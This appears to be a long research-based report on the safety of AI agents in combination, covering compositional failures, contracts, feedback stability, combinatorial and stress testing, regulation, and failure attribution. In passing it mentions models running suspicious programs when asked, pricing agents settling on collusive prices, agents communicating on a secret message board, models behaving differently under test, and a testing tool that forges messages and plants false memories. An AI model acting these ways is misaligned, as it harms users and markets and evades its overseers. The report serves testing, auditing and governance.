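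A tester who maps only one-to-one links, where a single capability is enough to make another possible, will miss a danger C that requires both A and B. Every chain of such links that ends in C starts from one capability. If two agents together can reach C on this map, one of them already has that capability and would have failed its own test, so two agents that pass alone always pass together. Linking A to C and B to C separately would make both harmless agents fail. The map needs a separate entry for "A and B together", which the tester will add only after thinking of that combination.

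A tester who knows all the rules and every agent's capabilities can use a short program to quickly work out everything a group of agents could do. But a company that tests one agent usually does not know which other agents that agent will interact with.

### How often safe parts combine badly

Rules that need several capabilities are common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks. This figure does not measure how often combinations cause harm, because such a rule can be as harmless as the one about prices and visas. It also depends partly on an automated method of spotting the rules, and Spera has not yet repeated the count on other data.

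In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations among *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an AI agent. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry and checked each for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 pairs, and an automated scan found a forbidden combination in 22.25% of them.

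A reviewer, helped by two language models, checked 200 of the combinations the scan had flagged. From this check, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% of the flags were real risks. With a further assumption, that comes to about 4% of all pairs, or 8,600.

A risky pair of skills leads to harm only if the model uses it. Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download and run a suspicious program, using skills that made this possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 made at least one of the dangerous calls in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate check, models complied most often when they had no skills installed. Compliance therefore depended more on the model than on the particular pair of skills, so this part of the study is weak evidence of interaction harm.

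Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured what agents did in a simulated environment. When one skill found a target and another could act on it, harmful outcomes reached 33.6%, compared with almost none when the agent had either skill alone. In another test, agents approved 15.7% of risky requests judged in isolation and 27.0% after reading another skill's advice, which contained no instruction to approve anything. Some of these results may be closer to misuse than to accident, since Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who may arrange the combination.

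The clearest experiment, reported in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), involves no attacker. Some AI agents update their own memory, instructions and tools as they gain experience, and developers may check each update separately. The paper gives a simple example of how separate checks can fail. One update adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account on file, and another adds a new account. Bob gains access to the new account only when both updates are made.

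Zhang and colleagues ran an agent with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the run with both was the only unsafe one and the agent's actions showed that the combination was responsible. In those cases, removing either update prevented the harm, so each was a but-for cause. For sets of three updates, they counted a failure only if every smaller combination was safe.

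| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs of updates | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates vary so much because the benchmarks contain different tasks and select combinations differently. All the runs also used one language model, so none of the figures is a general failure rate. But the 18 unsafe sets of three show that a tester who checks every pair can still miss a failure.

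Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of saved items grows. If an agent has ten saved items in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three of them. With 100 items in each, there are 1.03 million. Zhang and colleagues instead check likely combinations when the agent is about to act on them. With this method, failures remained in at most 1.27% of cases.

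### An old problem

The danger of combining two harmless things is hardly surprising, and Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have long studied how people combine minor permissions to gain a major one. Wang and colleagues also cite McCullough's earlier proof about *non-interference*, the property that secret activity has no effect on what outsiders can see. McCullough proved that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected.

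Telephone engineers call their version the *feature interaction problem*. It arose after computer-controlled exchanges made it easy to add services such as call forwarding. *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) describes a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding, which engineers may have designed and tested independently. If a second call arrives while the customer is on the phone, call waiting lets the customer answer it, but call forwarding sends it elsewhere. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives another example, in which a phone set to "do not disturb" rings anyway because the call was forwarded from another phone.

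These clashes were common. Griffeth examined eight ordinary telephone features in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, and 20 of the 28 possible pairs had known interactions. The network's software usually resolved a clash by switching one feature off. That is harder when competing firms supply the features and will not share information, a situation Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) considered in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*. AI agents with different owners are in much the same position.

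Spera replies that the counterexample's simplicity is a strength, because it shows that more careful design of the parts cannot remove the problem. That claim is too strong, because a regulator could forbid all agents from reading private files, and then no group of agents could leak them in this way. But the agents would also be less useful.

People who test AI still rely on separate checks of each component or system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that safety and fairness benchmarks measure properties of a component. Wang and colleagues found that security tools for skills mostly scan one skill at a time, and the EU AI Act's conformity assessment examines high-risk systems individually.

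Aviation regulators have been much more cautious. In his slides *Compositional Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. He knew of no stringent certification regime that accepted a safety case built from separate parts.

Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) uses Concorde's tyres to show why tests of the parts can miss dangers in the whole. A tyre maker can test strength, grip and resistance to heat, which cover the ways a tyre normally affects an aircraft. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. That danger might not exist on a different aircraft, so testing the tyre alone can't reveal it or rule it out.

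### Promises that fit together

Computer scientists can sometimes use evidence about a system's parts to prove that the whole system is safe. One way is to use *assume-guarantee contracts*, which are technical specifications, not legal agreements, that state what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that guarantees never to issue a refund above the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid limit information. If that service guarantees valid information, its contract satisfies the agent's assumption.

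Contracts can also permit useful behaviour that a stricter test would forbid. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. For example, the agents could be two warehouse robots at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait". If each robot may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both have to wait forever. If the second robot guarantees that it will wait, the first can safely enter.

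Guarantees that depend on each other need care. Suppose each robot guarantees to drive slowly if the other does. If both speed, neither has broken its guarantee. A sound version would require each robot to drive slowly at every step as long as the other has done so at all earlier steps, so that neither can be the first to speed. Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking all the guarantees together, for a team whose members they know in advance.

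A contract also shows when it is safe to replace a component. Let *A* be the set of conditions under which the old component's guarantee holds, and *G* the set of behaviours that the guarantee allows. As *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) sets out, a new component with conditions *A′* and behaviours *G′* can take its place if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

The new component must work in every situation the old one could handle, and must do nothing the old guarantee ruled out. A new version of the second robot that sometimes entered the aisle would fail this test, even if it drove better.

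Ordinary contracts describe what happens when everything works, but Rushby argues that contracts used to certify aircraft software must also cover failures. For example, the system that reverses an engine's thrust on landing may use data from the engine controller, but it must still behave safely if the data stop. Rushby adds that one component's failure must not cause a worse failure in the next. This kind of escalation happened in the 2025 Amazon Web Services outage.

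Rushby's method also requires *partitioning*, which means that a failed component can affect the others only through the data it sends or by doing its own job badly. It must not be able to corrupt their memory or use up their computing time. The shared computer system has to enforce this, because a failed component's own safeguards may not work.

### Loops with a gain below one

George Zames proved the *small-gain theorem* for feedback loops in 1966. A component's *gain* is the largest factor by which it can multiply a disturbance. Under the theorem, if two components are each stable alone and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is also stable.

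The reasoning is short. Suppose a disturbance of size *d* enters the loop, and the components have gains *g* and *h*. The total disturbance *x* is at most the original plus whatever comes back round the loop:

x ≤ d + g × h × x

If *g* × *h* is below 1, this gives

x ≤ d / (1 − g × h)

In the milder version of the drug shortage, where the loop gain was 0.9, an initial shortfall of 10 boxes could lead to a total shortfall of at most 100 boxes over all deliveries. The theorem guarantees nothing for the runaway version or for the book-price spiral on Amazon. A loop with a gain above 1 may still be stable if one reaction counteracts the other, so failing this test does not prove that a loop is dangerous.

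The theorem suggests a way to test a program without knowing which other program it will interact with. If every program had to have a gain below 1, any two of them would form a stable loop. The supplier's program would pass with a gain of 0.8, and the hospital's would fail with a gain of 1.5. The test only makes sense if inputs and outputs are in the same units, such as boxes.

Larger groups need a stricter limit. Suppose each program passes on a tenth of any disturbance in each of the others. Two such programs have a loop gain of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the pair is very stable. But in a group of twelve, each program reacts to eleven others, so a disturbance that affects them all grows by a factor of 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 each round. Every pair would pass, but the group would be unstable. A limit that is safe for ten programs may therefore be unsafe for twelve, and the number of programs in an open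 market isn't fixed.

### When evidence about the parts is enough

Both methods work only if the tester knows every way the components can affect each other. Software engineers can often arrange this by letting programs communicate only through fixed channels, but AI agents can also influence each other through shared files, web pages and ordinary language. When OpenAI's agents found one another on a secret message board in 2026, they used a connection that no contract between them would have listed.

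Each component must also keep its guarantee for every input the others may send. Testing a language model on a thousand inputs shows the largest gain among those thousand, but another input could produce a larger one. A simple program around the model can enforce a limit. For example, if the program stopped the hospital's agent from increasing an order by more than half the last shortfall, the agent's gain would be at most 0.5, however the model behaved.

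Numerical limits are easier to write than limits on conduct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, when language models translated planning tasks into a formal language, the grammar was correct about 96% of the time but the meaning at most 34.2%. A proof that an agent obeys a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. Newer models may translate better, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

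Even with good contracts, checking that they fit can be difficult. Dantas and colleagues found only two studies that verified groups of agents, and both treated the group as a single program. Also, no algorithm can determine in every case what a group of agents could bring about if the agents remember everything they observe but cannot see each other's internal state. A tester may still be able to settle particular cases, especially small ones.

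Finally, the components have to stay within the contracts the tester checked. A learning agent may change its behaviour after certification, and an open marketplace admits agents that did not exist during the tests. Each change would need a new check, and there may be no single company that has all the contracts.

A platform operator can avoid some of these problems by controlling what agents are able to do. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* describes systems that guarantee certain properties without relying on their components to cooperate, even if some are malicious. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents by isolating them and proving limits on the environment through which they act. The limits then hold for any agent, even an untested one, but someone still has to judge whether they are enough to make the whole system safe. A marketplace could use this method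 to guarantee that no agent spends more than its owner allows. It would be much harder to guarantee that sellers' agents never settle on a high price by reading a public list, because the marketplace is meant to let them read the list and choose their prices.

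## What a regime of interaction testing would require

If evidence about individual components cannot show that they are safe together, someone has to test them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. If each component has two versions in use, there are four times as many pairs to test (4,900) and eight times as many sets of three (156,800). Testing each combination separately would take far too long, but a single test run can check many of them.

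### Covering every pair in a few runs

A *covering array* is a list of test runs in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once. Suppose a hospital, a supplier, a warehouse and a delivery firm each have an old and a new version of their program. There are 16 ways to combine the versions, but five runs cover every pair:

| Run | Hospital | Supplier | Warehouse | Delivery firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
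| 1 | old | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new | new |
| 4 | new | new | old | new |
| 5 | new | new | new | old |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new, but any three columns contain only five of the possible eight. For example, no run uses the old hospital and supplier programs with the new warehouse program, so the tester would miss a failure that occurs only when those three versions run together.

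With fifty components, nine runs are enough to test every pair in all four combinations of old and new versions. The first run uses only old versions. Each component uses its new version in five of the other eight runs, which allows 56 possible schedules, so no two components need to share one. Any two components are both new in at least two runs, and because their schedules differ, each is sometimes new while the other is old.

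This method, *combinatorial testing*, works well if most failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that 76% of faults in a web browser needed at most two conditions to trigger them, and 95% needed at most three. No fault in any of the systems they considered needed more than six. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), which applies the method to machine learning, also starts from the finding that most software failures involve only a few factors.

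### Does this carry over to learning agents?

Kuhn and colleagues argue that testing small combinations can replace exhaustive testing if the software does not depend on complicated sequences of events and each setting has only a few possible values. Language-model agents meet neither condition, because what they do depends on everything that has happened so far and they exchange free text. Li and colleagues describe how an agent that condenses its notes to save space can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A test that ends before the agent condenses its notes would not reveal this.

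*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must divide continuous quantities into a limited set of values, so a price might become "low", "medium" or "high". But a pricing spiral can depend on whether a multiplier is 0.99 or 1.01, and both might fall into the same group.

Agents may also behave differently from one run to the next. If a combination causes harm in 5% of runs, a tester who runs it once will usually miss the harm. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so repeating each combination in the nine-run array that many times takes 531 runs.

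It is also uncertain whether failures among agents have simple triggers. *TestifAI* (2026) treats simple triggers as an assumption of the method, and notes that deep learning researchers have mostly used combinatorial testing to produce varied inputs, without modelling how interactions affect behaviour. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found sets of three updates that were unsafe although every pair was safe. Some failures depend on how many components are present, as with the twelve programs in the previous section that were stable in pairs but unstable as a group. If "new" in the nine-run schedule meant "switched on", no run would have all fifty components on at once. Adding one run with all of them on would fix that particular gap.

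Covering arrays are a good way to choose which versions and settings to run together, but testers need other methods to decide how long to run them and under what conditions.

### Simulations, stress and deliberate faults

In a shared simulation, several firms put their agents into one test environment that imitates the market or network where the agents will meet. Testers measure results for the whole group, such as prices, shortages or delays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the GovSim benchmark, in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

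If other firms will not take part, a company can test against imitations of their agents or copies of its own, but the results then depend on how closely these match the real agents. For example, a test with familiar partners would have wrongly predicted lasting high prices for the pricing programs that stopped cooperating when they met unfamiliar rivals.

A *stress test* puts a system under unusually heavy load and measures whether it and its safeguards keep working. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to run one every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes they reached in the previous six months. Doubling may not be enough, because in the busiest fourteen seconds of the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders alone traded at about twenty times the whole market's average pace over the three previous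 days.

Even a larger surge would leave out feedback if the tester scripted it in advance. In a real crisis, the firm's own sales change what other programs do next, but a recording of past orders cannot react. The tester also has to keep measuring after the surge ends, because a metastable failure continues after the load returns to normal.

*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose, such as by delaying a reply, corrupting a message or shutting down one agent. Testers then check whether the rest of the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. They can also insert known errors into the work that human supervisors review and count how many the supervisors catch. Fault injection is less useful when harm arises without a fault, as when two pricing programs settle on a high price while both are running normally.

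### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a system in stages, starting with a few agents that have limited powers and adding more if nothing goes wrong. This exposes the agents to real customers and rivals, but a small trial can miss harms that appear only at scale. For example, a trial of pricing software at only one of two competing German petrol stations would have shown no change in profit margins.

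A developer learns more from a staged release by measuring how quickly small disturbances fade. Take the programs that each pass on a tenth of any disturbance in each of the others. With six programs, a disturbance that affects them all halves each round, and about 3% is left after five rounds. With ten programs, it shrinks only to 90% of its size each round, and 59% is left after five rounds. Neither group has failed, so counting failures would show no difference between them, but measuring the fading would show the developer that a twelfth program would be dangerous.

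After release, a platform operator can monitor all the agents on its platform for signs such as prices that move together, and slow or stop the agents, much as stock exchanges pause trading. Each company sees only its own agents, so *Risks and Controls* recommends shared rules requiring companies to supply monitoring data. Monitoring can catch combinations that nobody thought to test, but only once they are affecting real people. Operators also cannot easily tell whether sellers' programs have learned to avoid competition or the sellers' costs have all gone up.

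### What a 7.1% pass rate means

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to combine several of these methods in a tool for testing and monitoring groups of language-model agents. It has three layers. The bottom layer connects the tool to different kinds of agent software. The middle layer can forge messages, plant false memories or impersonate a trusted agent, and it records what happens. The top layer runs tests for twenty risks and uses a language model to judge each result. Eight of the risks concern single agents, six communication between agents, and six the system as a whole.

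Wang, Zeng and colleagues tried the tool on 300 automatically generated groups of agents that did jobs such as coding, logistics and scheduling. On average, the groups passed 7.1% of the tests. The pass rate was 6.8% for single-agent risks, 13.2% for communication risks and 1.3% for system-level risks.

These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence about interaction harm. Agents that fail 93% of their individual tests are not separately safe, so a group of them can fail even if their interaction contributes nothing. Most of the tests also simulate attacks, and one "system-level" risk is a lack of adequate monitoring. To isolate interaction harms, a tester would have to select agents that pass their individual tests and then run them together.

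The judge also needs checking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call for systematic studies of its accuracy across different risks and models. If the judge runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same problems they do.

### Auditing the chain

A test that reports only the final result of a group of AI systems may not show what to repair. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors should examine the chain of components between an AI model and its user. They call this chain a "cascade", even if nothing in it has failed.

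One example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a suitable reply. Each component handles the information it receives reasonably, but together they turn a moment of stress into a formal workplace report.

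An audit of the language model alone would show that it responds sensibly to a crisis, while an audit of the finished chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how information changes at each step, vary the components' settings, and check whether safety features still work after other components have altered their inputs. The auditors would also record who controls each component, since the person who can see a problem may be unable to fix it.

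The position paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how many harms such audits would catch. The method is also harder to apply to AI agents that choose their tools while they work, because there may be no fixed chain to audit until a user makes a request.

### What the rules already demand

Financial regulators have the most detailed testing rules. The European Commission's RTS 6 supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. It requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially updating it. The firm must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also set limits in advance, including on the number and value of orders.

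RTS 6 does require one kind of interaction test. In *conformance testing*, a firm checks that its algorithm works properly with the trading venue's order-matching system and data feed. But the testing articles do not require a firm to run its algorithm against other firms' algorithms, and the flash crash arose from that kind of interaction. The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading concerns the wider market, yet each firm may try to meet it in its own test environment.

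Supervisors have applied these rules unevenly. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing in February to make national supervision, including that of testing, more consistent. According to the law firm Linklaters, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Such explanations would help an investigator after a crash, but explaining one algorithm is not enough to predict how several will behave together.

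The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. In many cases the provider carries out the check itself. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

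Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release, including their interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". A provider could meet both requirements without running its system alongside a competitor's. Most trading and retail pricing programs are not on the Act's high-risk list, so neither requirement applies to them.

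Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closest to asking for interaction tests. It advises organisations to test agents together as well as individually, to find behaviour that appears only when they work together. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that follows it cannot make another company include its agents in the tests.

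### Who could run the tests

The requirements for interaction testing depend on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can test them all together, as AWS could with the programs behind its outage. But the organisation may be wrong about which tier it is in. If a customer starts using an agent to talk to a company's chatbot, the system the company tested now includes an agent it doesn't control.

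Under *federated governance*, several organisations use a shared environment and accept common rules. Those rules can require everyone to join tests, while the platform operator provides the test environment and shares the results. Stock exchanges in the EU already have part of this system, because the law requires trading venues to provide facilities for members to test their algorithms. An exchange could also run several members' algorithms together in a simulated crash.

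The operator running the tests may profit from the harm they are meant to detect. In the earlier example of two shops, a marketplace that takes a 10% commission would earn $360 a day from each shop at the collusive price and $320 at the competitive one, so it would have little reason to look hard for algorithmic collusion. A regulator might have to design the tests or at least see the results.

In *open environments*, agents meet on public networks without a common authority, and nobody can summon all of them to a test. A company can test its own agent against simulated agents, including hostile ones, and watch for changes in its behaviour. But the company cannot establish that an unknown agent lacks an ability, because that agent may hide the ability during a test and use it later. Public bodies could fund shared test environments, but the agents most likely to cause trouble would not have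 to take part.

### Access, cost and retesting

Competitors have good reasons not to hand over their programs. A platform operator could let each firm connect a sealed copy that accepts inputs and returns outputs without revealing its code. Rivals might still learn about its strategy by watching its choices, so the operator would have to limit what each firm sees. Pricing programs that keep learning during a joint test may also learn to cooperate with the rivals they will meet in the market. The operator should therefore delete whatever the copies learned.

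Testing costs rise with the number of agents and repeats. The 531 runs that cover every pair among fifty components involve 26,550 agent runs. At an assumed $5 per agent run, one round of testing would cost about $133,000. That is small compared with the losses in a flash crash, but a lot for a market of small online shops.

Updates raise the cost of testing. If each of the fifty components changed once a month, there would be more than one update a day, and repeating the full set of tests each time would cost over $6.6 million a month. Retesting only what has changed is much cheaper. A tester can check one updated component against both versions of the other 49 with only two arrangements, one with the others all old and one with them all new. Running each arrangement 59 times takes 118 runs. However, these runs may miss failures that occur only when three particular versions are combined.

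Existing retesting rules are also poorly suited to interaction testing. Under RTS 6, a firm must test again when it substantially changes its own algorithm or when the trading venue materially changes its systems. A change in another firm's algorithm does not trigger a new test, even though it can make the old result worthless. *Risks and Controls* gives the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents but six months later may be competing with dozens for the same few places.

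Even a system that passed its tests recently may fail often. If 300 independent runs produce no harm, the tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1%. In a marketplace with 10,000 similar interactions a day, that could still mean up to about 100 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful because models can often distinguish the two. Li and colleagues add that benchmarks often test risks less thoroughly than the number of risks they cover suggests.

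A certificate that records only a pass would mislead the people who rely on it. It should list which versions ran together, how many agents took part, how long they ran and under what load, and it should expire when the real system moves outside those limits. Those details would also help a court decide whether a company that skipped a test, or relied on an old one, had been careless.

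## Reconstructing which system did what

If the patient in the drug shortage sues, the court needs to know which program acted at each point, for whom, on what information, in what version and in what order before it can decide whether anyone was careless. Each detail can change the answer. A program that cut a delivery may have responded sensibly to a wrong figure. The company may also have changed the program since then, so testing the current version may not show how it behaved at the time.

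### Why each firm's own records are not enough

The hospital's log would show the orders it sent and the boxes that arrived, and the supplier's log would show the orders it received and the boxes it shipped. Neither log would contain the other program's rule, so in each one the firm's own program would seem to behave reasonably and the other would seem erratic. An investigator would have to match the logs order by order, which requires shared reference numbers and synchronized clocks. If a program replies within 50 milliseconds and the two firms' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, the reply can appear to come before the order.

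Investigators of the 2010 flash crash needed nearly five months, even though a single exchange had recorded the buyer and seller in every E-Mini trade. AI agents often leave no comparable record. In a 2026 blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes an agent from one company that passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent. The agents choose which other agents to call while they work, so no person picked that combination, and the company using the first agent may not know that the third was involved.

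### How accurately failures can be traced

*Failure attribution* means using records to identify which component made a joint task fail, and at which step. The best-known benchmark for it, Who&When, was released in 2025 and contains logs of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents, mostly on questions that require web research and several steps of reasoning. The 58 "hand-crafted" logs come from a team that people designed, and the 126 "algorithm-generated" logs come from teams that software assembled.

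Each log has one *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action by the agent would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts chose this step by judgment and did not rerun the team with the step corrected.

The first results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model reading a whole log at once named the right agent in 51–54% of cases and the right step in about 13%.

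Newer methods look more closely at how errors spread. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turn each log into a map of which steps relied on which others. Liao and colleagues also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, train a small program on a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. These are among the best results of 2026 on Who&When:

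| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 33% | Not reported | 45% |

Each row gives the figures that the developers reported for their own method. Liao and colleagues list lower figures for the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, including 46% for the step on algorithm-generated logs.

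Identifying which step went wrong is much harder than identifying which agent did, partly because a log has many more steps than agents. Early mistakes are especially hard to find. A bad plan, for example, can look reasonable until something goes wrong much later. In one human-designed system that Chen and colleagues studied, a language model found the right step in 52% of cases when it fell in the last third of the log, but in only 8% when it fell in the first third.

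Failures are easier to trace when the records show everything each agent received as well as what it produced. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with records of both. A language model given these full records found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs. The Who&When dataset mostly lacks the inputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its cases cannot be reliably attributed without them. A company in a dispute over another company's agent usually starts with only that agent's outputs.

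Some scores are much higher because the errors are easy to spot. Jin and colleagues report 91% accuracy in identifying the faulty step on *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026. Its 12,326 failures come from replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that the inserted errors are often recognizable from their wording. In two of the agent systems, a simple program that scored the wording of each step separately found the error in 95–100% of runs.

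In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Language models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Xu and Gao did not test Jin and colleagues' method, but it was trained on the same benchmark and could have learned similar clues.

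### When several answers are defensible

A benchmark with one correct answer per failure may also count reasonable answers as wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three engineers, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

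The experts could disagree because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one analyst may expect a team to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. In and colleagues conclude that failure attribution often has no single right answer, and that language models do better when the benchmark allows for several. On the hand-crafted logs, the best model's ranking of suspect steps scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect match with the experts' combined ranking.

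Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary error, or a difference in how readily each expert marked a step. The experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues had full records and had to choose one step. They agreed fairly well even before discussing their answers, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Better records and a stricter definition can therefore settle some cases.

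But who gets the blame can also depend on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose one agent invents a price at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. The decisive error is step 3 under the Who&When definition, because correcting it would have saved the task. It is step 5 under the definition Chen and colleagues use, because the task could still have succeeded until the checker failed. If two companies ran these agents, each could cite a published benchmark to blame the other.

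### Harms with no single culprit

These benchmarks suit interaction harms even less well, because there may be no mistake to find. In the drug shortage, the decisive error under the Who&When definition would be the hospital's first enlarged order, only because it came before the supplier's first cut. If fifty hospitals placed similar orders, there might be no decisive error under that definition.

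*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for failures that several errors cause together, but its definition picks the error whose correction would reduce the failure most, so it still names one step. *Who&When Pro* also cannot represent a harm without a culprit, because every failure in it contains one deliberately inserted error. A method could score perfectly on any of these benchmarks and still blame an innocent party for an interaction harm.

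*AUDITA* (2026) lets agents share responsibility and considers the duties each agent has declared. In its experiments, naming a single culprit left out a joint cause in almost every incident, because an agent with a duty to prevent the bad outcome had also failed. But the method does not hold an agent culpable unless it broke a duty. If neither program in the drug shortage had broken one, the method would presumably be accurate in finding two causes and no culprit.

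### Replaying events with one component changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log cannot establish whether a step caused a failure or merely happened alongside the cause. Rerunning the events with one component changed is a stronger method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing the test environment as well, because a broken tool or a badly written test can make a correct action look wrong. If the same failure occurs when a component is moved to a different environment, that component is probably defective.

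Changing either system may be enough to prevent an interaction harm. In the drug shortage, the loop gain was 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Lowering the hospital's figure from 1.5 to 1.0, or the supplier's from 0.8 to 0.6, would stop the shortage from growing. A replay would therefore show that both rules mattered, but not which firm should have chosen differently.

The result also depends on the replacement value. If the investigator replaced the hospital's 1.5 with 1.3, the gain would be 1.04 and the shortage would still grow, which might seem to clear the hospital. Someone has to decide how a reasonable ordering program would behave, because that can't be determined from a replay.

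Language models' outputs are partly random, so an investigator comparing the original agent with a replacement has to run each version many times. Suppose a harm occurs in 60% of runs with the original agent and 40% with the replacement. The investigator would need about 97 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the runs would only show how often the harm tends to happen, and a court has to decide what would have happened on one particular day.

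The investigator must also restore the systems' environment exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and later continued from each one with the same fixed actions. The restored copies looked identical to the originals, but they lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when the environment's tools failed. When the tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 replays differed from the original run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 did.

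Restoring the missing position removed every difference. The copies had always agreed with each other even without it, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted a faulty replay. The experiment did not include a language model, and the differences never changed the final grade. But real settings contain far more that an investigator could miss, including other companies' agents, which may have changed since the harm occurred. Exact replay may also be impossible for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

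Replay has helped only modestly so far. Chen and colleagues reran working copies of the systems they studied, which raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%. When the evidence still fits several explanations, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises investigators to record the cause as unresolved.

### Logs at each handover and verifiable identities

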